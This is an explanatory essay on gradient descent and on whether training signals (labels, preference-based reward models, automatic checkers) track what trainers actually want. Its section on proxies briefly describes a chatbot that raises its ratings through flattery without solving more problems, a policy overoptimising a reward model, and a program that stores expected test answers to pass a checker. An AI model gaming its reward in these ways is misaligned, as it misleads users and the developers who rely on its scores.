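# Gradient descent as guided search, and when its training signal tracks real improvement

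## What training searches for and what guides it

Gradient descent is a method for finding a point where a function is low. It starts from a guess, measures the function's slope there, moves a short way downhill, and repeats. In machine learning it is the standard way to train neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind image classifiers, translation software and chatbots. Training lowers a score of how badly the network does its job. People choose how to calculate that score, and the score they choose may not measure the job well.

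A model is a function that takes an input, such as an email, a photograph or the first half of a sentence, and returns a label or a continuation. Its designers fix the function's general form but leave many numbers, called parameters, adjustable. Training searches for good values for these parameters. A very small model might predict the monthly rent of a flat as *w* × floor area + *b*, which has two parameters, *w* and *b*. The large language models behind chatbots have billions, but in both cases the parameter values determine the model's response to every possible input.

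To search, the trainer needs an evaluation signal, which scores a parameter setting or a single output during training. The most common kind is a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. Suppose a flat of 50 square metres rents for 1,000 euros and the current setting is *w* = 15 and *b* = 100. The model predicts 15 × 50 + 100 = 850 euros, which is 150 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 22,500.

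The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, at the current setting. Here the slope is −15,000 for *w* and −300 for *b*. Both are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising *w* lowers it fifty times as fast as raising *b*. A step changes all the parameters at once, moving each in the direction opposite its slope by the size of the slope times a number called the step size, or learning rate. With a step size of 0.00001, *w* rises to 15.15 and *b* to 100.003, the prediction moves to about 857.50, and the loss falls to about 20,305. The next step uses slopes computed at these new values.

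Gradient descent is much older than computers. In October 1847 Cauchy, in *Méthode générale pour la résolution des systèmes d’équations simultanées*, proposed it as a way to solve the six-unknown equations for the orbit of a heavenly body. He showed that a small enough step against the slopes lowers the function by roughly the step size times the sum of the squared slopes. (For the flat, that estimate is 2,251 and the actual fall is 2,195.) He was much vaguer about where the steps end up. Lemaréchal (2012), in *Cauchy and the Gradient Method*, points out that the search can settle at a low point that does not solve the equations, and that the fuller paper Cauchy promised does not seem to exist. A century later Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, proved that, under certain conditions, a stepwise search reaches its target even if every measurement contains random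 error, so long as the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3. These steps shrink fast enough for the errors to average out and slowly enough for the search to cover any distance. Modern training uses the same idea, because it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of the data. Backpropagation computes the slopes for a network with many layers by working backwards from the error at the output, layer by layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method famous, though they were not the first to find it. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) traces its explicit form to a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa that did not mention neural networks, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) lists further versions by Werbos in 1974 and Parker in 1985.

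### Simon's safe

A thought experiment from Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates how much a guiding signal can help a search. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, which gives 100^10 combinations, or a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Someone trying them blindly should expect to go through about half of them, fifty billion billion, before the door opens.

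Now suppose the safe has a defect, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar turns the first dial until it clicks, then moves on to the next. Each dial takes about 50 tries on average, so the whole safe takes about 500. The safe has as many possible combinations as before, and the same number of them open the door. The clicks cut the work by a factor of 10^17 because the burglar can now detect when a combination is partly correct.

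Simon used the safe to argue that, in both problem solving and evolution, a search becomes selective when information comes back from what it has already tried. A mathematician proving a theorem, for instance, judges whether each new expression is closer to the goal and pursues or drops that line accordingly. Simon named previous experience as a second source of selectivity, because someone who has solved a similar problem starts with the paths that worked last time. This too has a counterpart in training, since developers often start from the parameters of an already trained model.

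The factor of 10^17 does not carry over to neural networks. Simon himself cautioned that the safe example may exaggerate the saving because it treats all combinations as equally probable. His other example in the essay gives a smaller saving. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the phone interrupts the work. The one who builds in stable groups of ten finishes watches about 4,000 times as fast as the other.

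A click, unlike a slope, marks the final position of one dial, which the burglar never has to touch again. Parameters are rarely so independent. In the rent model, the best *w* for that one flat is 18 if *b* is 100 and 20 if *b* is 0, so it makes no sense to finish *w* before turning to *b*. A slope shows only which direction is better from the current position, and the trainer has to find out how far it stays better. But it gives a direction for every parameter at once, which matters a great deal in a network with too many parameters for anyone to try even a small fraction of the combinations.

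Simon assumes that each dial on the safe clicks only at its correct setting. In a variation that is not in his essay, each dial clicks only at one wrong setting. The burglar would notice nothing odd during the search, which would still take about 50 tries per dial and 500 in total, but the door would stay shut. Even learning that all ten clicks were false would rule out only one setting per dial, leaving 99^10 combinations, about 90 per cent of the original number. If the burglar instead knew that exactly one click was false, but not which, there would be at most 990 more combinations to try.

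Some real safes have false clicks. Schneier on Security's *Robot Safecracking* describes a household safe in which one rotor has twelve notches, eleven of them decoys for anyone who works by touch. The owner found the true notch by measuring. It was about a hundredth of an inch narrower than the rest, a difference too small to feel by hand.

Anyone who trains a model therefore has to ask whether the signal shows which way to move, and whether moving that way leads to what the trainer wants. A safe with no clicks fails the first test, since the only feedback is the handle, which stays stuck until all ten dials are right. The safe with false clicks passes the first test but fails the second. The trainer can't tell true clicks from false ones by the speed of the search, because both searches run equally fast.

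The burglar can run his test by pulling a handle. In training, the equivalent test may be slow or expensive, or nobody may know how to carry it out, so it helps to distinguish what people want from what they measure. The true objective is what the people training the model want, whether or not they can measure it. For a customer-service chatbot, it might be that customers get their problems solved. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true objective, such as the average star rating customers give after a chat. A proxy gain is a rise in the proxy with no matching rise in the true objective. If the average rating climbs from 4.0 to 4.5 because the chatbot has become more flattering, while the share of solved problems stays the same, the entire half-star increase is a proxy gain.

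Almost all training uses a proxy for the true objective, and this works when the proxy rises and falls with that objective. But gradient descent lowers whatever loss it is given, and the calculation doesn't include anything the trainer wanted but left out of that loss.

### Where the signal comes from

The rent model gives one number for each flat. A chatbot could give any of countless replies to the same question, and for models like this it is useful to think in terms of a policy: the model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Asked for the capital of Australia, a policy might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. A reward is a score for an output, where higher is better, for example 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The average reward of this policy on this question is then 0.7, and training should shift the parameters so that the average goes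 up. (Multiply a reward by −1 and it becomes something to lower, like a loss.)

Somebody or something has to supply the score. In current practice the evaluation signal usually has one of three sources.

**Labelled or recorded data.** People pair each input with the output they want, such as a photograph with the word "cat", and the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. Recorded data can be used without anyone writing labels. A stored text already contains the next word, so a language model can train by predicting each word from the words before it. The first of the two questions is easy to answer here. If the model gives the recorded word a slightly higher probability, the loss goes down slightly, so there is a slope to follow. The second question is harder, because the loss measures agreement with the data. Where the data contains a common error, a model that repeats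 it scores better than one that corrects it.

**A reward model trained on preferences.** Many tasks have no single right output. Few people could write the ideal letter of condolence, but most can read two letters and choose the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any output. They then train the policy to produce outputs that score highly. These are two successive searches, and each can introduce error. The raters may prefer something other than what the developers want, such as a confident answer over a correct one. The reward model may also score inaccurately when outputs are unlike any that the raters compared, and training can push the policy towards those outputs. If it pushes too far, the result is overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the true objective has stopped improving.

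**An automatic checker** is a program or model that marks some kinds of output right or wrong without a person judging each one. It might run code against a set of tests, or compare the final number in a piece of mathematics with a known answer. A checker can mark huge numbers of outputs, and if it is an ordinary program, flattery doesn't affect its marks. But it measures only what it checks. If a program has to pass five tests, one that simply stores the five expected answers gets full marks and is useless on a sixth input. A pass-or-fail mark also doesn't show how close a failed output came to being right. A program with one faulty line can score 0, the same as a program that is nonsense from start to finish.

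Developers often use all three on the same model. They start with recorded text, then use preferences for tone and helpfulness, and checkers for mathematics and code. A chatbot's answer to a programming question can therefore reflect what people wrote online, what raters liked and what the tests happened to cover.

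## Replacing enumeration with gradient steps

The simplest way to find good parameters is to try every setting and keep the best. This would work for the rent model, where ten values of *w* and ten of *b* make only 100 pairs. But ten values for each of *n* parameters make 10^*n* settings. That is ten billion settings for ten parameters, and for 80 it is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ten values per parameter is also a coarse grid, and using 100 values for each would square the number of settings.

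Choosing test points more cleverly does not help much unless the searcher knows something about the function. Suppose each of the *n* parameters lies between 0 and 1, and the function is Lipschitz, meaning that if no parameter moves by more than *d*, the height changes by at most *K* × *d*. Nesterov (2012) proves in *Lecture 1* that a search which only measures heights may need at least (*K*/2ε)^*n* measurements to get within ε of the lowest value.

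In his proof, an opponent makes up the function during the search. He divides the space into *p*^*n* equal boxes, each 1/*p* wide. The opponent answers 0 at every point the searcher tests. If the searcher stops after fewer than *p*^*n* tests, at least one box is untested, and the opponent can say that the function dips to −*K*/2*p* at that box's centre. The centre is 1/2*p* from the sides, so the dip is no steeper than the rules allow. The searcher's best value is 0, which is *K*/2*p* above the minimum. An evenly spaced grid achieves this bound, so no method beats it in the worst case.

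Nesterov (2018) calls this guarantee very pessimistic in *Nonlinear Optimization*, the opening chapter of his lectures on convex optimisation. In his example, with ten variables, *K* = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100^10 measurements, the same as the number of combinations on Simon's safe. At a billion measurements a second, the search would take about 3,200 years, and adding an eleventh variable would increase that to 320,000. In the book's introduction, he writes that "in general, optimization problems are unsolvable".

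Knowing the slope at each point as well as the height would not guarantee that the searcher finds the lowest point. The opponent could report a height and slope of 0 every time and still hide a smooth dip in the unchecked box. Gradient descent takes far less computation because it solves an easier problem. It tries to make the next point lower than the current one, without guaranteeing that it will find the lowest point.

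### How far to trust a slope

Cauchy's estimate of how far a step lowers the function holds only for small steps. To find how small they must be, let *x* be the current parameters, *g* the gradient there, |*g*| its length (the square root of the sum of the squared slopes) and η the step size. Assume that moving a distance *d* changes the gradient by at most *L* × *d*. *L* bounds the curvature, which is how sharply the function bends.

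At the start of the step, the function falls at a rate of |*g*| per unit of distance. After a distance *t* the slope may have weakened, but by no more than *Lt*, so the rate is still at least |*g*| − *Lt*. Adding up these rates over a step of length *s* gives a total fall of at least |*g*|*s* − *Ls*²/2. The step has length η|*g*|, and substituting that for *s* gives the descent inequality:

f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)|g|²

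The function is guaranteed to decrease if the bracket is positive, which means a step size below 2/*L*. The guaranteed decrease is largest at a step size of 1/*L*, where the function drops by at least |*g*|²/(2*L*). Nesterov gives the same figure for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate dips, but the argument above doesn't require convexity.

For the flat in the rent model, *L* is 5,002. With the earlier step size of 0.00001, the bracket is 0.975, which explains why the actual fall was 2,195 rather than Cauchy's estimate of 2,251. That step size was also much too small. A step size of 1/5,002, about twenty times larger, would have brought the prediction to 1,000 euros in one step. At 0.0005, which is above 2/*L*, the error would change sign and grow by half at every step.

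With one flat, only one direction matters. A function with two such directions shows why choosing a step size is harder in general. Take f = ½(*x*² + 10*y*²), a valley ten times as curved across (*y*) as along (*x*), and start from (10, 1). The gradient is (*x*, 10*y*), which is (10, 10) at the start. *L* is 10, so any step size below 0.2 is safe.

| Step | Position, step size 0.1 | Loss | Position, step size 0.25 | Loss |
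|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 1) | 55 | (10, 1) | 55 |
| 1 | (9, 0) | 40.5 | (7.5, −1.5) | 39.4 |
| 2 | (8.1, 0) | 32.8 | (5.63, 2.25) | 41.1 |
| 3 | (7.29, 0) | 26.6 | (4.22, −3.38) | 65.9 |

With a step size of 0.25, each step multiplies *y* by −1.5, so the search bounces across the valley and lands farther from the valley floor each time. After ten steps the loss is above 16,000. But the first step at this size lowers the loss more than the first step of the good run, because it moves further along *x* while *y* is still small. Comparing the two step sizes after a single update would therefore favor the wrong one.

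The safe run gets *y* exactly right in one step but needs 43 more to bring *x* below 0.1, because each step removes only a tenth of what remains. The steepest direction limits the step size, which makes progress slow in the flattest direction. If the valley were 1,000 times as curved across as along, the safe step size would be 0.001 and bringing *x* below 0.1 would take about 4,600 steps. Much of the practical work on optimisers (the update rules that developers use in place of the plain step) addresses this problem, for instance by giving each parameter its own step size.

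Developers training a large network don't know *L* in advance, and the curvature changes during training. Cohen, Kaur, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with a fixed step size, computing each gradient from the full training set, and tracked the largest curvature. It usually rose to about 2/η and then hovered just above that value. The loss went up and down from one step to the next but kept falling over longer stretches. So the descent inequality explains why a step size can be too large, but it does not describe how these networks train, since they make progress at curvatures where it no longer guarantees any. In practice, developers find the step size by trying several on short or small runs, and most change it during training.

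### How many steps, and what each one costs

The inequality also limits how many steps the search needs. Suppose the trainer wants to reach a point where the gradient is shorter than ε, and let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. With a step size of 1/*L*, every step taken while the gradient is at least ε long lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2*L*). The loss can fall by at most Δ, so the search reaches such a point within 2*L*Δ/ε² steps.

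The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. *ORF523* (2013), a set of Princeton lecture notes, calls a similar result for convex functions "astonishing" and credits it with making gradient methods so suitable for large problems. Each step still has to update every parameter, so the work per step grows in proportion to *n*, while the number of grid points grows exponentially.

The formula can also be very loose. For the valley above, with Δ = 55, *L* = 10 and ε = 0.1, it allows 110,000 steps, though the search needs only 44. But nobody can improve the formula much without assuming more about the function. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (2017) reports a lower bound of 1/ε² when the only assumption is a limit on curvature. If the curvature itself also changes at a limited rate, no deterministic method using heights and slopes can beat 1/ε^(12/7), a modest saving.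 If the function is a bowl, an improved form of gradient descent needs only about 1/ε steps, apart from a logarithmic factor.

The absence of *n* from the formula has two caveats. The first is that *L* and Δ may themselves grow with *n*, which isn't visible until they are worked out for a particular function. Consider the loss ½(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)². Its curvature along the direction in which all the parameters increase equally is *n*, so *L* is *n*, and with a million parameters the step size has to stay below two millionths. If every parameter starts at 1, Δ is *n*²/2.

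The more serious limitation is that the search only finds a point where the gradient is small, which can be the bottom of the best valley, the bottom of a poor one, or a plateau far from any bottom. Simon's safe without clicks is flat almost everywhere, so a search for a small gradient would almost always stop at its starting point. Gradient descent's 2*L*Δ/ε² steps don't provide the guarantee about the lowest value that the grid gave with exponentially many evaluations.

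All this assumes that the trainer can compute the gradient quickly. The direct way is to evaluate the loss once, then nudge each parameter in turn and evaluate it again, which takes *n* + 1 evaluations for *n* parameters. With a billion parameters and a tenth of a second per evaluation, one step would take about three years.

Backpropagation avoids this by sharing work between the slopes. Take a tiny network with two layers and one parameter in each. The input is 2, the first parameter is 3, and their product is 6. The second parameter is 4, which makes the output 24. The target is 20, so the squared error is 16. Now work backwards:

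- Raising the output by a small amount raises the loss 8 times as much (twice the error of 4).
- The second parameter multiplies 6 to make the output, so its slope is 8 × 6 = 48.
- The middle value reaches the output through the 4, so its slope is 8 × 4 = 32.
- The first parameter multiplies the input 2 to make the middle value, so its slope is 32 × 2 = 64.

The calculation finds the 8 once and uses it for both parameters. If a thousand parameters fed into the middle value, all thousand slopes would reuse the 32, and each would need just one more multiplication. Each operation in the forward pass has a small, fixed number of matching operations in the backward pass, however many parameters there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports that a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much.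 The step that took three years now takes well under a second. This method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values (here the 6) from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

### One step in a random landscape

*Gradient descent in Gaussian random fields as a toy model* (Chouza, Roberts and Zohren, 2018) calculates how useful a gradient is compared with guessing, in a landscape simple enough to allow an exact answer. The height at any point is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearby points have similar heights, but the similarity fades over a distance of about 1, so the heights of points several units apart are almost unrelated. The search starts at a random point and takes a single gradient step of the best size.

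In 500 dimensions, the expected height after that step is −13.56. Blind sampling draws a height from the same bell curve each time, and the chance of a draw that low is about 3.5 in 10^42, so matching the step would take more than 10^41 tries on average. In one dimension, the step reaches only −0.385, which blind sampling matches in about 2.85 tries on average.

The difference arises because the gradient has one component per dimension. Each component is a random number of typical size 1, and the squares of 500 of them add up to about 500, so the slope in the steepest direction is about √500, or 22.4. A step of length 1 would lower the height by 22.4 if the slope stayed constant, but the slope weakens along the way, so the actual drop is smaller by a factor of √*e*, about 1.65. Blind sampling gains nothing from extra dimensions because the heights follow the same bell curve however many dimensions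 there are.

Chouza and colleagues estimated that the lowest point within a distance of 1 from the start has a height of about −22.36. One step therefore gets about 60 per cent of the way down to that height. They checked the formulas by simulating a 500-dimensional landscape and taking a step from each of 10,000 starting points, at 20 step sizes. The average results closely matched the formulas.

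A gradient takes more computation than a guess, but this barely affects the comparison. Even without backpropagation, the searcher could measure the gradient with 501 evaluations. If those evaluations were spent on blind guesses instead, the best would typically be around −3.

Neither the 10^41 nor the 10^17 from Simon's safe describes real training. A training loss comes from data and the network's design, so its landscape isn't random in this way. It usually can't fall below zero, whereas the random landscape has arbitrarily low points. The calculation also covers a single step of the ideal size, but someone training a real network takes many thousands of steps without knowing the ideal size. Blind sampling is also a weak baseline, because a searcher who made small random changes and kept the good ones would do better, even without using slopes.

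In a second experiment, a little closer to practice, Chouza and colleagues replaced a neural network with a fixed random landscape and trained parameters that select a slice of it to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. With 5,000 dimensions, the accuracy on new digits was over 96 per cent. Under the single-step theory, the best step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension, so it should fall by a factor of 3.2 between 500 and 5,000 dimensions. In the experiment, the step size at which training collapsed fell from about 0.13 to about 0.03, a factor of roughly 4. That is decent agreement for a theory of one step, and it suggests that the mechanism (many small slopes adding up to one large one) also works outside the random field, although the size of the advantage is specific to that field.

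### Where the slope runs out

An old objection to gradient descent is that it can get stuck. At a local minimum the slope is zero and every small move raises the loss, so the search stays there even if a much lower point exists elsewhere. At a saddle point the slope is also zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, like the height of the ground around a mountain pass.

No general proof can dismiss this objection. Nesterov considers the puzzle of whether stones with given whole-number weights can be split into two piles of equal weight. He writes down a polynomial that has a slope at every point and whose lowest value is 0 exactly when a fair split exists. The puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. If gradient descent always found the lowest point of such functions quickly, it could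 solve every case of the puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Saddle points rarely trap gradient descent, though they can slow it down. Take f = *x*² − *y*², with a saddle at (0, 0) and a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies *x* by 0.8 and *y* by 1.2. A search that starts with *y* exactly 0 ends at the saddle, but if *y* starts at one millionth, the search escapes, and *y* reaches 1 after 76 steps. Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, proved that from a random start, with a small enough step size, the chance of ending at a saddle of this kind is zero. Their proof puts no useful limit on how long the escape takes. Du, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed functions with a series of saddles where escape takes impractically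 long, and showed that adding small random nudges to the search prevents this. Training on small batches already adds nudges of a sort.

Poor local minima would be worse, since a small nudge does not get the search out, but they may be rare in high dimensions. For a flat point to be a minimum, the function has to curve upwards in every direction. If each of 500 directions curved up or down by the toss of a coin, the chance that all of them curved up would be about 3 in 10^151. Real curvatures aren't independent, so the number itself means little. But in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) found that in small networks, the higher the loss at a flat point, the more directions led down from it, as the argument predicts. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff,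 Mathieu and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion by treating the loss as a random landscape, in which the local minima lie in a band close to the lowest value. That result depends on simplifying assumptions that no real network meets.

Small networks do have bad local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) studied networks with 6 to 20 units trained to copy another network of the same size, which guaranteed that a perfect solution existed. They proved that poor local minima exist even then, and in their experiments gradient descent often ended in one. This happened much less often when the trained network had slightly more units than the one it was copying. The extra parameters made the search easier, even though they enlarged the space that a grid would have to cover.

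The most direct evidence from larger networks is that training can reach a loss near zero, which leaves no room for a much better minimum. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave 50,000 small photographs random labels and trained standard image networks on them. The networks learned to reproduce the labels almost perfectly. There was no pattern to help, so local minima evidently did not stop the search even on an unpromising task. (The resulting models are useless on new photographs. Whether gradient descent itself favours settings that work on new data is a separate dispute.)

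Researchers can't run the same test on language models. Text is partly unpredictable, so the lowest achievable loss is well above zero, and nobody knows its exact value. A training run could level off far above that minimum without anyone being able to tell from its loss. Researchers can still study how the loss falls, and the recent evidence looks more like the long valley in the table above than a series of traps. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss of a language model as a river at the bottom of a steep-sided valley. With a large step size, the search travels quickly along the river but bounces between the valley's sides, so the loss hardly seems to improve. When the trainer reduces the step size, the search settles towards the bottom and the loss drops sharply. If this picture is right, a loss that has stopped falling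 may mean only that the step size is too large for the progress already made to show.

If uneven curvature slows training, optimisers that correct for it should help, and they do, but not by much on large models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared new optimisers with AdamW, the usual one for language models, after tuning each carefully. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Local minima have not been the practical obstacle that early critics feared. For the largest models, though, the evidence for this is that training keeps producing better models, and nobody has measured how far those models are from the best setting of their parameters.

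### No search is best on every problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) raise a more sweeping objection in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They consider every function that assigns one of a finite set of scores to each setting in a finite list. Averaged over all these functions, any two search methods that never test the same setting twice perform equally well. Gradient descent, adapted to such a list, would do no better on average than blind guessing or a method designed to move uphill.

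A small case shows why. Suppose there are three settings, each scoring 0 (good) or 1 (bad), which makes eight possible functions. One searcher tests the first setting and then the second. Another tests the first, then goes to the second if the first was bad and to the third if it was good. Both find a 0 within two tests on six of the eight functions. No other plan does better, because the scores already seen don't help predict the rest. Whatever the first test shows, the next setting is good in half of the remaining functions.

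The theorem is correct, but its weak point is that it averages over functions that are nearly all pure noise, where neighbouring settings have unrelated scores. A training loss, by contrast, comes from a fairly short program applied to highly regular data, and a small change in one parameter normally changes the loss by a small amount. Even a little regularity is enough. The landscapes of Chouza and colleagues are random except that nearby points have similar heights, and the gradient step's advantage of 10^41 is an average over such landscapes.

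The lower bounds in Nesterov's *Complexity and Simplicity of Optimization Problems* (2012) show the same thing without any averaging. The number of evaluations grows like 1/ε^*n* for functions in general, but like 1/√ε for smooth bowls. With ε = 0.01 and ten variables, that is 10^20 evaluations against 10, ignoring constants. A modest assumption makes even the stone puzzle easier. Trying every split of 100 stones means checking about 10^30 cases, but if the weights are small whole numbers adding up to 10,000, a method in Nesterov's slides needs on the order of a million operations. He also remarks in the slides, though not about this theorem, that "statements proved for all numerical schemes are usually silly".

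A related theorem applies to learning from data. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that real datasets are far more compressible than typical random ones, and that neural networks are likewise biased toward simplicity. They found that language models gave higher probability to simple sequences than to complicated ones, even before training, when their parameters were random.

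The theorem still rules out defending gradient descent as a good search method in general. Any defense has to identify something about the particular loss that makes nearby slopes informative. For most losses computed by a neural network from recorded data, decades of practice are evidence that the slopes are informative. A pass-or-fail mark on a long program is different, because almost every small change to the program leaves the mark unchanged.

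## What to do when the signal has no slope

A pass-or-fail mark on a long program can be accurate and still give the trainer no direction to follow, like Simon's safe without the clicks. Parity is a simpler example. The input is a list of bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is their product, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The reward is always accurate, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose there are 50 bits and a model multiplies 49 of them but ignores the last. It gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, because the ignored bit is −1 half the time. A coin toss would do as well on average. There are 2^50 rules of the form "multiply these bits and ignore the others", about 10^15, and all but one of them score 50 per cent.

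A neural network can move gradually from one such rule towards another, but its average reward stays almost flat along the way. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, cite earlier work suggesting that the number of examples networks need grows exponentially with the number of bits. The reward is already perfectly accurate, so improving its accuracy would not help.

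### From scores to a direction

A pass-or-fail mark jumps from 0 to 1, but the probability that a policy gives to each output changes smoothly with its parameters. The average reward therefore changes smoothly too, and the trainer can follow its slope. Write π(*y*) for the probability of output *y*, R(*y*) for its reward and J for the average reward:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs. The rewards are fixed numbers, so only the probabilities have slopes:

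∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The last step uses the fact that the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. This turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs, which the trainer can estimate by sampling. The trainer draws some outputs, scores each one, multiplies each score by the gradient of that output's log probability, which backpropagation computes, and averages the results. The trainer doesn't need to differentiate the reward. This formula is called the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm based on it is REINFORCE, from 1992.

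Suppose a policy answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7 and "Sydney" with probability 0.3, and one parameter shifts probability between them along an S-shaped logistic curve. The slope of the log probability is then 0.3 for "Canberra" and −0.7 for "Sydney". With a reward of 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney", the average of reward times slope is 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 × (−0.7) = 0.21. Differentiating the probability of "Canberra" directly also gives 0.21.

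Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves this average unchanged, because the log-probability slopes average to zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7). A well-chosen constant makes the estimate less erratic when the trainer has only a few samples. PPO, for years the standard policy gradient method for language models, trains a second network to estimate what to subtract. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

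advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two outputs in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right output gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of every word in the two right outputs and lowers it in the six wrong ones, regardless of which words mattered. GRPO also limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for moving far from the starting policy.

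If all eight outputs in a group are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the group contributes nothing to the reward's gradient. When a fraction *p* of outputs succeed, the chance that a group of eight is mixed, meaning it contains both outcomes, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^8 − *p*^8. This is 99.2 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, but 7.7 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent. The trainer then generates about 104 outputs for each mixed group, and about 10,000 if the success rate is 0.01 per cent. Larger groups do not solve this. At a 1 per cent success rate, a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance of being mixed, but it takes eight times as many outputs, and the expected share that succeed is still 1 per cent.

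A trainer can predict much of the trouble beforehand by sampling the policy on each problem and counting successes. Problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves waste computation.

Mixed groups are necessary for learning but not sufficient. A policy that guesses the parity of 50 bits is right half the time, so nearly all its groups are mixed and give a gradient. But the gradient from one input pushes the policy towards +1, the gradient from another that differs by a single bit pushes it towards −1, and over many inputs these gradients almost cancel.

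### Worked examples before rewards

Tsilivis and colleagues made the parity task learnable without changing the accuracy of the reward. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, from scratch on lists of 50 bits. A quarter of the training sequences had a long answer that gave the running product after each bit, reaching the parity in 50 easy steps. The other three quarters gave only the parity.

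The model was first trained on ordinary next-word prediction. After more than ten million sequences, it was still right only half the time when it always chose the most probable continuation. Yet it had learned the long method. When Tsilivis and colleagues sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, a quarter were long and almost always correct. The rest were short guesses that were right half the time, so the overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5 per cent.

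The most probable answer was never a long one because stopping early was more probable than continuing. Suppose the first bit is +1 and the model has just written +1. This could be the start of a long answer, which has a probability of 0.25, or a complete short guess, which has a probability of 0.375 (half of 0.75). Stopping is more probable, so the model stops. The two probabilities are equal when a third of the training sequences are long, which is roughly where accuracy jumped in the experiments.

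The second stage rewarded correct final answers. Almost all the long answers are correct, but only half the short ones are, so long answers make up 0.25/0.625, or 40 per cent, of the correct ones. Retraining the model on only its correct answers, as one of the three algorithms in the experiments does, therefore raises the share of long answers to about 40 per cent, which is already above the threshold. The next two rounds raise it to 57 and then 73 per cent, because each round doubles the odds of a long answer. In the experiments, accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent after very little of this training, and the typical answer grew from one step to 50. The other two algorithms, GRPO and REINFORCE, also worked.

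The reward worked here because the model got some of its right answers by a method that works on every input and the rest by luck. Without long examples, all the right answers would have been lucky, and rewarding them would have taught the model nothing. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simplified model that the two-stage recipe works efficiently unless long examples are exponentially rare in the number of bits. They also found that starting the rewards too early could produce long answers that were still wrong.

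All this assumes that the training text already contains correct worked solutions. That is reasonable for school mathematics, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta behaved similarly when trained on a mixture of short and long maths solutions. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a model would find the method from rewards alone for a problem whose solution nobody has written out.

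### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model that scores on a continuous scale, rather than all-or-nothing, can still produce very little slope, because the policy gradient depends on how much the scores differ between the outputs that the policy actually produces. In the Canberra example, the slope of 0.21 is also the variance of the reward, the average squared distance from its mean. If a reward model scored "Canberra" 0.51 and "Sydney" 0.50, it would still rank them correctly, but the slope would fall to 0.0021.

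Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this case, and developers routinely put rewards on a common scale. The harder case is a reward model that gives gibberish 0 and every fluent answer between 0.98 and 0.99. Its scores vary widely overall, but a policy that writes only fluent answers gets almost the same reward for every answer.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that low reward variance makes training slow however accurate the reward model is, where accuracy is the share of output pairs it ranks in the right order. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time in the theorem is ten times as long. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the higher derivatives small,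 so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

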